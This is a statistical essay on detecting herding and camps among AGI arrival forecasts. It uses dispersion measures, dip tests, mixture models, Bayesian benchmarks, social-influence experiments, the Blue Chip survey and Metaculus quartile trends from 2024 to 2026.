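The IQR copes well with extreme answers but badly with a divided group. Take 100 people in two equal camps, one centred on 2030 and the other on 2060. Within each camp the dates form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 years. If w is the early camp's share, the variance of all the dates is:

2² + w(1 − w) × 30²

For equal camps the variance is 4 + 225 = 229, so the standard deviation is 15.1 years. The quartiles fall at the middle of each camp, so the IQR is 30 years.

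Now suppose 30 people move from the late camp to the early one. The variance becomes 4 + 144 = 148 and the standard deviation falls to 12.2 years. Both quartiles are now inside the early camp, at about 2029 and 2033, so the IQR is 4 years. The camps are still 30 years apart, and the 20 people left in the late camp disagree with the majority as much as before. The same figures would result if nobody changed their mind and the organisers recruited another 150 people from the early camp.

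Most of the fall in the IQR happens when the early camp's share passes 75%, because the upper quartile then jumps across the gap between the camps. The IQR is about 27 years with 74% of people in the early camp and about 5 years with 76%, so two people in a survey of 100 can cause the drop. The standard deviation is the better measure here because it changes smoothly, but it also falls when one camp grows and the other shrinks.

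By contrast, herding within the camps barely changes the standard deviation or the IQR of the whole group. If everyone in the original group copied the leaders of their own camp until the standard deviation within each camp fell from 2 years to 6 months, the overall standard deviation would fall only from 15.1 to 15.0 years, and the IQR would stay at 30. Yet this may well be the most common kind of herding, since people talk mostly to those they agree with.

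Forecasters may well remain split into camps on AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt et al. (2026) for the research organization RAND, reports that even colleagues with similar training and evidence often disagree widely about when AGI will arrive. Much of their disagreement must therefore come from how they interpret the data, and more shared evidence may not remove it.

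Adamczewski plotted respondents' probabilities of FAOL by 2080 and by 2100 from the 2023 survey and found one large cluster near zero and another near 100%. The HLMI answers had no such strong division in any year. The FAOL clusters look like camps, but probabilities can cluster even when dates don't. Suppose people's medians are spread evenly between 2030 and 2150, and each person's own uncertainty is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 years. Only the 11% of people whose medians are within about six years of 2090 would give a chance between 10% and 90% of arrival by that year. Everyone else would give a chance below 10% or above 90%. The FAOL pattern could therefore appear without camps if respondents' individual uncertainty was small compared with their disagreement, so an analyst looking for camps should examine the dates themselves.

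### One person with two peaks

A single person can also hold both views, putting half their probability around 2030 and half around 2060 because they expect AGI either soon or, if current methods stall, much later. If 100 people all believe this, their averaged distribution is the same as that of the two equal camps, provided that each person in the camps is nearly certain of their own date. Nearly all the variance in the camps comes from disagreement. When everyone shares the two-peaked view, the between-forecaster spread is zero and all the variance comes from each person's own uncertainty.

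Individual medians can't always separate them either. Someone with 51% of their probability around 2030 and 49% around 2060, again with a standard deviation of 2 years for each peak, has a median of 2034. Someone with the weights reversed has a median of 2056. These two people agree almost completely, but their medians differ by 22 years, and a group of people like them would seem to form two camps.

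Several forecasters argue for something close to this shape. Patel wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast site in June 2025 that AGI would come "this decade or bust". The computing power used to train leading models had been growing more than fourfold a year, and he argued that limits on chips, electricity and money would end that growth around 2030. Progress would then depend on better algorithms, which would become harder to find, so the yearly chance of AGI would fall sharply. He called his own distributions "super wide" and thought the world might still look fairly normal into the 2040s.

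80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* estimates how large the slowdown could be. AI chips already take up about half of the most advanced manufacturing capacity. From 2029, the supply of chipmaking machines could limit growth in chip production to about 20% a year. With more efficient chips, computing power would then grow by about 50% a year, compared with three- to fivefold a year recently. If growth in the research workforce also slowed sharply, progress that used to take two years could take five to seven. But by then AI might be contributing enough to research to keep progress going. The article gives a 40% chance to a fast scenario, 30% to a medium one that ends before 2036, and 30% to everything else, including decades of near-normality.

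Neither forecast clearly has a second peak. If the fast scenario lasts until the end of 2029, the 80,000 Hours figures imply about 12 percentage points a year until then and 5 a year from 2030 to 2035, which is one peak followed by a long slope. A second peak would appear only if the yearly probability rose again, for example because researchers expected a new approach to mature in the 2050s. Forecasters who think a breakthrough is necessary seldom claim to know when it will come, so the later part of their distribution is more likely to be a broad hump than a sharp peak.

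The median of such a distribution is unstable. The 80,000 Hours article says its probabilities can shift by 25 percentage points "depending on the day". The stated probabilities put the median around the start of 2032. Moving 25 points from the fast scenario to the last category would push it beyond 2036, and moving 25 points the other way would bring it to early 2029. Day-to-day changes in one person's view could therefore cover most of the distance between two supposed camps.

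Other people can cause the same swings. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a debate with Tsvi, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski admits that his timelines have depended heavily on whom he last talked to. His median for superintelligence was decades away after talking with Tsvi or another sceptic, but less than ten years away after talking with Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects it much sooner. Demski also describes two views that would justify such different dates. Language models may have many separate faults that companies can fix one at a time, or they may have one fundamental fault that only a really new idea can overcome. His changes were sensible if each conversation gave him new reasons to favour one view. But if he was hearing the same arguments again and leaning towards whoever he was talking to, he was herding, though towards a different camp each time. In a group of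 forecasters like him, the spread would depend on who had recently talked to whom.

### Testing for camps

Hartigan's dip test, named after the statisticians J. A. and P. M. Hartigan, measures how far a set of answers departs from a single peak. The analyst applies it to people's central dates:

1. Draw the cumulative curve of the n dates, a staircase that rises by 1/n at each one.
2. Find the single-peaked distribution whose cumulative curve stays closest to the staircase. Such a curve gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it.
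3. Measure the largest vertical gap between the two. This is the dip.
4. Draw thousands of random samples of n dates from an even spread, which has no camps, and calculate the dip of each. If fewer than 5% have a dip as large as the real one, reject the idea of a single peak.

For two very tight camps, the dip is about half the smaller camp's share, so it is 0.25 for a 50/50 split and 0.10 for 80/20. A dip of 0.10 is strong evidence of more than one peak with 100 people, but not with ten, because chance produces dips of that size too often in such a small sample.

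The test can also miss real camps that overlap. Two equal bell curves with the same standard deviation merge into one peak unless their centres are more than two standard deviations apart, so camps centred on 2030 and 2045 with standard deviations of 8 years form a single peak. Rounding can cause the opposite error, because people favour answers such as 10, 20 or 50 years, and in a large survey the resulting spikes can look like separate peaks. Adding a few random years to each rounded answer and checking whether the result holds partly addresses this.

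A *mixture model* goes further and estimates each camp's size, centre and width. The analyst guesses these figures, calculates the probability that each person belongs to each camp, and then recalculates the figures, weighting each person by those probabilities. The analyst repeats these steps until the figures settle. Two bell curves need five numbers (two centres, two widths and a share), while a single curve needs two, and the extra freedom always improves the fit. To correct for this, analysts commonly use the Bayesian information criterion, under which they accept the second camp only if it raises the logarithm of the likelihood by more than 1.5 × ln(n), which is 4.5 for 20 people and 6.9 for 100.

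Passing that hurdle doesn't prove the camps are real. One bell curve fits a single group with a long late tail badly, so the model tends to use a second curve to cover the tail. That curve then looks like a "late camp", even though its members share nothing but late dates. Fitting the model to the logarithm of the time remaining reduces this risk. The calculation can also shrink one camp onto a single forecaster, where a width of zero gives a perfect fit, so the analyst has to set a minimum width.

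Once there is good evidence of camps, the analyst can measure the spread within each one, where imitation among allies would show up, and separately track the camps' sizes and the distance between their centres. Dividing people at a convenient date instead can make a single group look like two compact camps. For example, splitting a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 years down the middle gives halves with standard deviations of 9 years and averages 24 years apart. People should also stay in the same camp from one round to the next. If they switch camps when they change their minds, each camp keeps only those who still fit, and its spread can fall without any imitation.

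False camps are most common in small groups, and named forecasters usually come in small groups. If six people's dates are drawn at random from an even spread, each of the five gaps between neighbouring dates has a (1/2)⁴, or 1 in 16, chance of covering more than half the range from earliest to latest. Three of these gaps have at least two people on each side, and no two gaps can both exceed half the range. So 3 times in 16, or 19% of the time, six people with no real camps will appear to form two, separated by a gap wider than all the others combined. For ten people the figure is below 3%.

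### Comparing whole distributions

The medians of 2034 and 2056 overstated a tiny disagreement because they ignored the rest of each person's distribution. The *Wasserstein distance* takes all of it into account. It is the area between two people's cumulative curves, F and G:

W = ∫ |F(t) − G(t)| dt

W is the smallest average distance, in years, that one person's probability would have to move to match the other's. For the two people with nearly equal peaks, 2% of the probability has to move 30 years, so W is 0.6 years. For two bell curves of the same width, W is the distance between their centres.

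To measure a group's spread, the analyst calculates W for every pair of forecasters and averages the results. The average is zero if every forecaster has the same two-peaked distribution. If the group is instead split into two equal camps, each certain of a date 30 years from the other's, half of the pairs in a large group are 30 years apart and the average is 15 years. With an 80/20 split, the average falls to 9.6 years, a much smaller drop than the IQR's, which is from 30 years to 4. A fall in the average can mean either that the camps moved closer or that one of them grew.

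A small difference in the tails can make W very large. If one person puts 1% of their probability 10,000 years later than the other does, that alone adds 100 years to W, and if two people give "never" different probabilities, W is infinite. The solution is to measure the area between the curves only up to a common cut-off, such as 2100. A difference in the chance of arrival before then still counts, because it leaves a gap between the curves up to the cut-off.

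The distance also combines disagreement about dates with differences in confidence. Two bell-curve forecasts centred on 2040, with standard deviations of 5 and 20 years, are 12 years apart by this measure. If the less confident forecaster became more certain, W would shrink even if neither central date changed. Research on herding should report W alongside the spread of the medians, and only where individual distributions are available, such as the approximate ones from the curves fitted to AI Impacts' answers.

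## How much agreement shared evidence would produce, and what imitation adds

The no-herding benchmark requires a model of how people revise their beliefs when they learn the same facts. *Using Analysts' Forecasts to Measure Properties of Analysts' Information Environment* (Barron, Kim and colleagues, 1998) sets out such a model for forecasts of company earnings, and *The Time Series Convergence of Dispersion in Financial Analysts' Forecasts* (Le Bell, 2014) treats it as the standard one. The model also works for AGI arrival forecasts if the unknown quantity is the logarithm of the time remaining.

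### Building the benchmark

Call the true logarithm of the time remaining y. Each forecaster has three pieces of information about it:

- a prior belief, centred on m, which all the forecasters share;
- a common signal x, such as a published benchmark result, which all of them see;
- a private signal zᵢ, such as forecaster i's own experience of using AI at work, which nobody else sees.

Each signal equals y plus a random error that follows a bell curve, and the errors in different people's private signals are independent. The *precision* of a signal is 1 divided by the variance of its error, so a reliable signal has a high precision. Let the prior have precision a, the common signal c and each private signal s. By Bayes' rule, a forecaster's best estimate is the average of the three, weighted by precision:

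μᵢ = (a × m + c × x + s × zᵢ) ÷ (a + c + s)

Precisions add up, so the variance of the forecaster's own distribution is:

V = 1 ÷ (a + c + s)

Two forecasters have the same prior and the same common signal, so only their private signals separate them. Each private signal has a weight of s ÷ (a + c + s), or sV, and the private signals vary between people with a variance of 1 ÷ s. The variance between the forecasters' estimates is therefore:

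D = (sV)² × (1 ÷ s) = sV²

If only shared evidence arrives, c rises and V falls, but s stays the same. D then falls in proportion to the square of V:

D₂ ÷ D₁ = (V₂ ÷ V₁)²

This happens because forecasters who share more evidence give less weight to their private evidence. If each forecaster's own standard deviation halves, the standard deviation between forecasters falls to a quarter.

The rule still holds when forecasters start from different priors, as AGI forecasters surely do. The part of the estimate that differs between people becomes (a × mᵢ + s × zᵢ) × V, which also shrinks in proportion to V. With a shared prior, D cannot exceed V, because s is only one part of the total precision. If a group's medians vary by more than a typical member's own uncertainty, its members must differ in some other way, such as in their priors, or be overconfident.

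### Adding imitation

Suppose each person reports a mixture of their own estimate and the group's average estimate μ̄:

Reported estimate = (1 − w) × μᵢ + w × μ̄

The *imitation weight* w is 0 for someone who ignores the group and 1 for someone who simply repeats the average. Everyone's distance from the average shrinks by a factor of 1 − w, so D shrinks by a factor of (1 − w)². The average itself doesn't move. Rearranging gives an estimate of w:

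w = 1 − √(observed D ÷ benchmark D)

In an invented example, each forecaster's own standard deviation falls from 1.0 to 0.8 between two surveys, and the standard deviation between forecasters falls from 0.75 to 0.40. The variance V therefore falls from 1 to 0.64, so shared evidence alone would have reduced the spread between forecasters to 0.75 × 0.64 = 0.48. The observed spread is 0.40, so w = 1 − 0.40 ÷ 0.48, or about 0.17.

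Measured in years, imitation adds little. If the central forecast is 10 years away in both surveys, the IQR of the medians starts at 10.6 years. Shared evidence alone would reduce it to 6.6 years, and imitation reduces it further to 5.5. Most of the convergence therefore comes from shared evidence, and detecting the part due to imitation takes a fairly large sample. With separate samples of n people in each survey, the standard error of w is roughly (1 − w) ÷ √n. With 50 people per survey, the 95% interval around a w of 0.17 runs from −0.06 to 0.40. Distinguishing that w from zero takes about 100 people per survey, even if the analyst knows the forecasters' own standard deviations exactly.

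The passage of time can also be mistaken for imitation. Forecast dates that nobody has changed drift apart on the logarithmic scale as they get closer, and each person's own uncertainty widens in the same way. Because the benchmark squares the change in own uncertainty, it predicts a larger increase in the spread between people than occurs, and the shortfall looks like imitation. For dates about 10 years away, a single year in which nobody learns anything would produce a w of about 0.1. The analyst can avoid this by counting years from the first survey in both rounds.

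### When the assumptions fail

The estimate of 0.17 depends on several assumptions. Each row of the table changes one of them and keeps the figures in the example.

| What happened between the surveys | Spread expected without imitation | Implied w |
|---|---|---|
| Only shared evidence arrived | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| Shared and private information grew at the same rate | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| All the new information was private | 0.68 | 0.41 |
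| Private information lost 31% of its precision because some of it became public | 0.40 | 0 |
| Evidence justified an own standard deviation of only 0.9, and the rest was unearned confidence | 0.61 | 0.34 |
| People read the new shared evidence differently | 0.60 | 0.33 |

*New private information* preserves disagreement among forecasters. Someone who spends a year testing AI systems learns things that others don't, so s rises along with c. If the two grow at the same rate, D falls in proportion to V instead of V². An analyst who assumes that all the new evidence was shared will then underestimate imitation.

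The opposite error occurs when private information becomes public. Employees of an AI company may know about a result months before the company publishes it. Publication moves that knowledge from s to c, so forecasts converge faster than the simple benchmark allows. In the example, if private information lost 31% of its precision this way, that would explain the whole fall to 0.40 without any imitation. This is a serious problem for AGI forecasts because companies publish so much of what their staff already knew. The method of Barron and colleagues uses forecast errors to estimate the precision of shared and private information separately, but it needs past outcomes, and AGI has none.

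*Unequal precision* matters less. Suppose half the group has private information four times as precise as the other half's, and shared evidence cuts the average V from 1 to 0.64. The spread of their forecasts then falls by 34%, instead of the 36% that the simple rule predicts. The gap can be larger if half the group has no private information. For example, if the other half's private signals are three times as precise as the shared information, and the shared information then doubles in precision, the spread falls by 33% instead of 44%. In a large group, unequal precision always makes the spread fall by less than the rule predicts, so differences in expertise can hide imitation but can't create a false appearance of it.

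*Overconfidence* doesn't affect the ratio of the two surveys' figures if it stays constant, for example if everyone always reports a standard deviation half as large as it should be. Giving private signals too much weight doesn't affect the ratio either, provided people do so equally in both surveys.

Growing overconfidence distorts the result, and imitation may cause that overconfidence. Imitators may become surer when they see others agree with them, and so report a narrower distribution as well as a date closer to the average. The analyst would wrongly attribute the narrower distributions to shared evidence. In the worst case, no evidence arrives. People move 36% of the way towards the average, which cuts the spread from 0.75 to 0.48, and they become sure enough from seeing the agreement to cut their own standard deviations from 1.0 to 0.8. The calculation then gives a w of exactly zero,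 although imitation caused all the convergence.

*Different readings* of the same evidence can also cause disagreement. One forecaster might regard a high score on a programming test as a major step towards AGI, while another suspects that the test questions were in the training data. In the table's last row, the new evidence is as precise as one person's private signal, and people's readings of it vary with a standard deviation of 1.0, so a typical reading is too early or too late by a factor of two or three. Such disagreement may persist even as evidence accumulates.

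### Whether shared evidence must lead to agreement

The main result in favour of eventual agreement is a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, sums it up as "All rational (and not too opinionated) agents will agree given enough common data". The theorem concerns two people who start with different beliefs about an endless sequence of observations, watch the same sequence and update by Bayes' rule. If they agree on which events have a probability above zero (Miller and Sanchirico, 1996, *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*), each assigns probability 1 to their forecasts of the whole future sequence eventually becoming practically identical.

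QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* illustrates the theorem with a sceptic who expects a coin to land heads 11% of the time and an optimist who expects 89%. The true rate is 65%. (For a coin with a fixed rate, the guarantee strictly comes from another theorem, but the pattern is the same.) After 600 flips, their predictions for the next flip are only about one percentage point apart. Their forecasts of the entire future take longer to converge. The largest gap between the probabilities they give to any future event has fallen from 0.99 to 0.23, and halving it again takes roughly four times as many flips.

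AGI forecasters are much less likely to reach agreement this way. No evidence will change the mind of someone who is certain that machines will never match people, so the theorem's condition fails for them. For everyone else, the theorem describes only what happens in the long run, not how soon they will agree. AGI will also arrive only once, so forecasters can't learn its date from repeated trials as they learn a coin's bias. They have to infer it from evidence such as test scores and spending on chips, which requires knowing what that evidence implies about AGI.

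*Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) studied people who are unsure what their evidence implies. In its example, a university president considers a candidate for promotion after hearing that a certain journal publishes only exceptional work. A few more papers in that journal would make the president keener on the candidate, but two thousand more would make the president doubt that the journal publishes only exceptional work.

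Something similar could happen with AI. Suppose two people start with a 50% chance that AGI is near, and then AI systems pass nine out of every ten new tests. The first person thinks such a high pass rate is four times as likely if AGI is near, and ends up at 80%. The second thinks it is four times as likely if AGI is far off, because only shallow tests would be so easy to pass, and ends up at 20%. Further tests with the same pass rate will not bring them together, because they agree on the results but disagree about what the pass rate implies.

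Acemoglu and colleagues prove that disagreement can last even when each person is almost certain about how to interpret the evidence and almost certain of eventually learning the truth. Whether it lasts depends on how much probability people give to very surprising pass rates. Under the regularity conditions of their main example, disagreement can last if those probabilities fall slowly, as in a power-law tail, but not if they fall as quickly as in a bell curve. They also show that people's beliefs can come very close together for a long time and then separate again, so convergence over five years does not guarantee a lasting consensus. A group that stays divided may still contain many imitators.

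### Learning from other people without herding

Even a correctly estimated w doesn't measure herding by itself, because other people's forecasts contain information. For example, an outsider might have a median of 20 years away, with a standard deviation of 0.8 on the logarithmic scale. A colleague at an AI company then describes an unpublished measurement that, taken alone, points to 5 years and is three times as precise as everything the outsider knows. The outsider should move three-quarters of the way on the logarithmic scale, to about 7 years, and reduce the standard deviation to 0.4. This large shift towards one person's view isn't herding, because the measurement justifies all of it.

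Suppose nine other people repeat the colleague's figure, and the outsider mistakes the repetitions for nine further measurements. The outsider's median moves to 5.2 years and the standard deviation falls to 0.14. This mistake moves the date by less than two extra years but makes the outsider almost three times as sure as the evidence warrants. Double-counting can therefore distort people's stated confidence more than their central dates.

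In the model, ideal reasoners would agree completely. Anyone who knows the shared evidence, the number of forecasters and the precisions can work out the average private signal from the average forecast. Everyone who does so reaches the same answer, which makes D zero and w equal to 1 without any herding. They also have good reason to be more certain. If 20 forecasters from the example pooled their private signals after the second survey, each forecaster's own standard deviation should fall from 0.8 to 0.29, whereas copying the average without learning from it would justify no fall.

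A simple average of their forecasts is a poor substitute for this pooling. Each of the 20 forecasters gives the shared information a weight of 64%, so the average does too, but the pooled answer would give it only 8%. If the shared evidence is misleading, the average stays close to the misleading date, even though the group's private signals could have corrected it. Forecasters who exaggerate their private information can therefore make the average more accurate while making their own forecasts less accurate.

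### Why people imitate or exaggerate

*Has herding undermined the collective wisdom embodied in the Blue Chip consensus?* (Ferderer and Freedman, 2016) reviews the main theories of herding. One is the *information cascade*, which Abhijit Banerjee and the team of Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch proposed separately in 1992. In this theory, people decide one after another, and each sees the earlier decisions but not the reasons for them.

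For example, suppose people announce in turn whether AGI will come "early" or "late", and each has a private clue that is right two times out of three. If the first two say "early", the third should say "early" even if their own clue says "late", because two clues outweigh one. The same is true for everyone after that. A thousand people may say "early", but only the first two announcements contain any information. If people who face a tie follow their own clue, the group settles on the wrong answer one time in five. That is better than relying on a single clue, which is wrong one time in three, but far worse than combining all thousand clues.

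Each person in this cascade reasons correctly, so none of them is herding in the strict sense. Herding begins when someone treats the third and later announcements as new evidence. Cascades also depend on crude announcements. A forecaster who gives an exact date reveals more, because a private clue pointing to a late arrival will usually make the date at least a little later, which attentive readers can notice. Cascades are therefore more likely among people who only say whether they expect AGI "this decade" than among people who publish full distributions.

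Reputation is another motive for imitation. In a 1990 model by David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein, professionals follow one another to seem competent, since a mistake looks more like bad luck when everyone else made it too. This motive may be strong among AGI forecasters, because their colleagues will wait years for the outcome and until then can judge them only by whether their dates seem reasonable.

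Some rewards push forecasts apart instead. Marco Ottaviani and Peter Sørensen studied contests in which the most accurate forecaster wins the whole prize, and people who give the same winning answer share it. Suppose a contestant's best guess matches the consensus, and the standard deviation of rivals' forecasts is 0.4 times the standard deviation of the contestant's own uncertainty. If the contestant moves a fifth of their own standard deviation away from the consensus, their chance of being exactly right falls by only 2%, but there are 12% fewer rivals at the new position to share the prize with. A desire for publicity can also push forecasts apart.

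Anti-herding of this kind makes w negative, and it can offset the effect of herding on the group's spread. If half the forecasters have a w of 0.4 and the other half have a w of −0.4, the overall spread grows by about 8%. An analyst would conclude that the group was exaggerating slightly, even though half its members were imitating heavily.

### Experiments on social influence

In an experiment, researchers can control the evidence. For *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues recruited 144 students in Zurich and divided them into 12 groups of 12. The students answered six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had registered in 2006, and gave five estimates for each. They saw nobody else's answers on two of the questions, the group's average after each round on another two, and every member's estimates on the other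 two. They earned money for estimates within 40% of the truth, more if they were closer, and nothing extra for agreeing with others.

No new facts arrived between rounds, so without social influence the spread should have stayed about the same, and it did when students worked alone. When they saw other people's estimates, the spread fell sharply, but the group's collective error did not fall significantly. The truth also ended up nearer the edge of the range of estimates. Lorenz and colleagues counted the estimates on each side of the truth and took the smaller number, which can be at most 6 in a group of 12. Social influence lowered this number by about one. Students also became more confident, which would lead the benchmark to underestimate imitation.

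These results don't show that the students were wrong to listen to one another. When people move towards their own group's average, the average stays where it is, so its error can't improve. Individuals can still gain, because of an identity that Lorenz and colleagues themselves use:

Average individual squared error = squared error of the group's average + variance of the estimates

If the variance falls and the group's error stays the same, the typical member must have become more accurate. Farrell (2011) argued that individuals benefit in a published comment on the experiment, *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*.

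In *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014) let people exchange reasons as well as numbers. Students in three conditions, with 92 to 96 in each, answered 16 questions twice. In two conditions, groups of 8 to 10 discussed each question online for 90 seconds between their answers. The spread of estimates fell on 88% of the questions when students earned money for the group's accuracy and on 81% when they earned it for their own. In both conditions, individual estimates became significantly more accurate on 75% of the questions. For example, the median error for the height of the world's tallest building fell from 2,093 feet to 948 in one condition. Students who worked alone did not improve on any question.

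Gürçay and colleagues also reanalysed the Zurich data with their own statistical tests and measure of accuracy, and found that social influence had helped there too. This may be partly because the most accurate people changed their answers less than others on most questions, which moved the groups towards better information. Their model is similar to the one above, but uses the group's median instead of the average and a different w for each person. Someone who thinks that four people in a group of ten would do worse than them gives their own estimate a weight of 40%, so their w is 0.6.

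The effect of seeing other people's estimates also depends on who sees whose. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) placed people in networks of 40 and compared them with others who revised their answers alone. Northwestern University's summary, *How does network structure influence the wisdom of crowds?*, reports that group estimates improved in decentralized networks but became less accurate in centralized ones, where a few people have much more influence than the rest. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that the effect of centralization depends on how the first estimates are distributed.

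Showing people a single consensus figure may strengthen imitation. *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence* reports an experiment in which people followed others substantially more when they saw an average than when they saw the individual estimates. Metaculus shows its users a combined forecast, so they may imitate more than people who read several named forecasters and see how much those forecasters disagree.

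### Convergence among professional economists

The closest long-running parallel to AGI forecasting is perhaps the Blue Chip survey, which every month since 1976 has asked about 50 professional forecasters to predict American economic growth. It names the forecasters and publishes their predictions, so they can easily copy one another. Ferderer and Freedman found that the variance between forecasts made 18 months ahead fell from 0.83 in 1977–1993 to 0.25 in 1994–2011, a drop of 70%.

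Part of the explanation is that the economy became calmer. The average error of a naive forecast, which repeats the previous year's growth, fell by 27%. Ferderer and Freedman argue that this is far too little to explain a 70% fall in disagreement, but the 70% is a fall in variance, which is in squared units. The standard deviation between forecasters fell by 45%. A calmer economy also has the same effect in the model as a more precise shared prior. If the forecasters' own standard deviations also fell by 27%, the benchmark variance would fall by 72%, slightly more than the observed 70%, and an estimate of w based on the spread alone would be about zero.

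The case for herding therefore depends on accuracy. The consensus should have become more accurate as the economy became easier to predict. Instead, its average error at 18 months rose from 1.13 to 1.27 percentage points, although the increase was not statistically significant.

Ferderer and Freedman suggest that shared models were one cause. From the mid-1980s, the firm Laurence H. Meyer & Associates supplied clients with a version of its economic model that ran on personal computers, and encouraged them to start from the firm's forecast or the Blue Chip consensus. The firm won the survey's accuracy award in 1993 and 1995, which may have attracted more imitators. Its model emphasized demand and was poorly suited to the unexpected rise in productivity that followed, and the consensus underestimated growth by around two percentage points each year from 1997 to 2000. People who use the same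 model can make the same mistakes without seeing one another's forecasts, and AGI modelers who share data or code face the same risk.

A weaker reward for standing out may also have contributed. The award began in 1981 with a $5,000 prize that the organizers never raised, although matching its original value would have taken $13,000 by 2015. Winners declined the money from 2009, and the organizers later dropped it. Press coverage also declined. *The New York Times* covered the winner every year from 1981 to 1986, and *The Wall Street Journal* published its last article about one in 1997. But the award depended only on forecasts made each January for the same year, and disagreement fell much more at the 18-month horizon than at the 9-month horizon. The prize's decline therefore does not explain the largest part of the convergence well.

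## The spread of Metaculus forecasts since 2020

Metaculus updates its combined forecast continually, so its published quartiles are the closest thing to a running record of AGI forecasts. Unlike the Blue Chip survey, it doesn't publish each person's forecast.

### The published quartiles

Reports from 2020 to 2023 mostly quote medians. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* gives medians for the weak question of 2050 in early 2020, October 2042 about a year before the article, and January 2026 when it appeared. The median did not fall steadily between these dates, since it was as early as 2032 in August 2020 and back at 2047 by October 2021. *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 24 March 2023) put the weak median a little over two years away and the strong median about ten. *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, on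 the prediction market Manifold, gives a range of 2026 to 2047 for the strong question. This is wider than any IQR in the table below, but it is undated and may not be an interquartile range.

Full quartiles for the strong question exist from December 2024 onwards.

| Date | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile | Forecasters | IQR (years) | Ratio of quartiles' time remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
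| December 2024 | Jul 2027 | Jan 2032 | Apr 2043 | 1,437 | 15.7 | 7.0 |
| February 2025 | Oct 2026 | Apr 2030 | Apr 2038 | 1,499 | 11.5 | 8.0 |
| August 2025 | Nov 2027 | Jul 2032 | Dec 2041 | 1,741 | 14.0 | 7.1 |
| 30 October 2025 | Oct 2028 | Jun 2033 | Jun 2045 | about 1,800 | 16.7 | 6.6 |
| Mid-2026 | Mar 2028 | Nov 2030 | Oct 2036 | about 1,900 | 8.6 | 5.9 |

Where the exact day is unknown, the ratios are measured from the middle of the month, which can shift them by 0.1 or 0.2. The date of the last row is less certain. Metaculus listed its quartiles beside an already resolved question about Italian gas stocks on 15 May 2026, so they date from after that day and no later than October. The table assumes 1 July, and other days in that period give ratios from 5.6 to 6.9. The number of forecasters rises from row to row, so the rows are at least in the right order.

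Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, a copy of the question page made on 15 March 2026, shows only a median, September 2032. The median therefore moved earlier by almost two years in the following months, and much of the narrowing in the last row may have happened then too.

The weak question has a much smaller spread.

| Date | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile | Forecasters | IQR (years) | Ratio of quartiles' time remaining |
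|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Sep 2025 | Dec 2026 | Oct 2029 | 1,554 | 4.1 | 6.5 |
| Early 2025 | Sep 2025 | Oct 2026 | May 2029 | 1,581 | 3.7 | about 7 |
| July 2025 | Dec 2025 | May 2027 | May 2030 | 1,663 | 4.4 | 11 |
| August 2025 | Jan 2026 | Apr 2027 | Jun 2030 | 1,674 | 4.4 | 12 |
| Mid-2026 | Sep 2026 | Sep 2027 | Nov 2029 | about 1,800 | 3.1 | about 15 |

Neither question had resolved by the date in the last row. The median date for the weak AGI question has moved nine months later in about a year and a half, so the time remaining until that date has shrunk by only about nine months.

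### Why the two scales disagree

Between December 2024 and February 2025, the strong question's IQR fell by more than four years, yet the ratio of the quartiles rose from 7 to 8. Both figures are correct. The ratio can be rewritten as:

Ratio = 1 + IQR ÷ time remaining to the lower quartile

When both the IQR and the time remaining to the lower quartile shrink, the ratio of the first to the second falls only if the IQR shrinks by a larger percentage. In those two months the IQR shrank by 27%, but the time to the lower quartile fell by 37%, from 2.6 years to 1.6, so the ratio rose. From February to October the IQR grew by 45% and the time to the lower quartile by 79%, so the ratio fell even though the forecast got wider in years.

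Some of the rise to 8 came from the passing of time. If both forecasts are measured from mid-December, the ratio rises only from 7.0 to 7.3, so the forecasters' revisions barely changed the proportional spread.

Changes in the median explain most of the change in the calendar IQR. Between December and February, the median went from 7.0 years away to 5.1, a fall of 27%, and the IQR fell by the same percentage. In all five rows the IQR is about twice the time remaining to the median (between 1.9 and 2.3 times, whatever day is assumed for the last row). The curve has kept roughly the same shape, stretching when AGI seemed further away and shrinking when it seemed nearer. In early 2025 the forecasters mostly just moved their estimates of AGI's arrival closer and then back again, which on a plot of the IQR alone would have looked like a sudden convergence followed by an equally sudden divergence.

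The longer comparison, from December 2024 to mid-2026, is better evidence of narrowing. The lower quartile moved eight months later and the upper quartile six and a half years earlier. The ratio of the upper quartile to the lower fell from 7.0 to 3.6 if both forecasts are measured from mid-December 2024. If each forecast is measured from the day it was made, the ratio fell only to 5.9, or hardly at all if the last forecast dates from October. The ratio fell on both measures, but the size of the change is very uncertain.

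The ratio is close to useless for the weak question. It more than doubled while the IQR fell by a quarter, because the lower quartile was only weeks away. The ratio is about 10 if the last row dates from mid-May and over 100 if it dates from mid-September. After 23 September it is undefined, because the lower quartile is in the past. The calendar IQR is the only sensible measure here. Its fall from 4.1 years to 3.1 is unsurprising, because the median date went from two years away to a little over one.

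### What the quartiles leave out

These quartiles belong to a single combined curve, so they don't show how far apart the forecasters' central dates are. A post copied by Longterm Wiki gives quartiles of December 2026 and March 2039 for the strong question and mistakenly calls them the quartiles of "the individual predictions", which would mean that half the forecasters had central dates between those years. With the same quartiles, every forecaster could have had a central date in 2030, or a quarter of them could have had central dates later than 2045.

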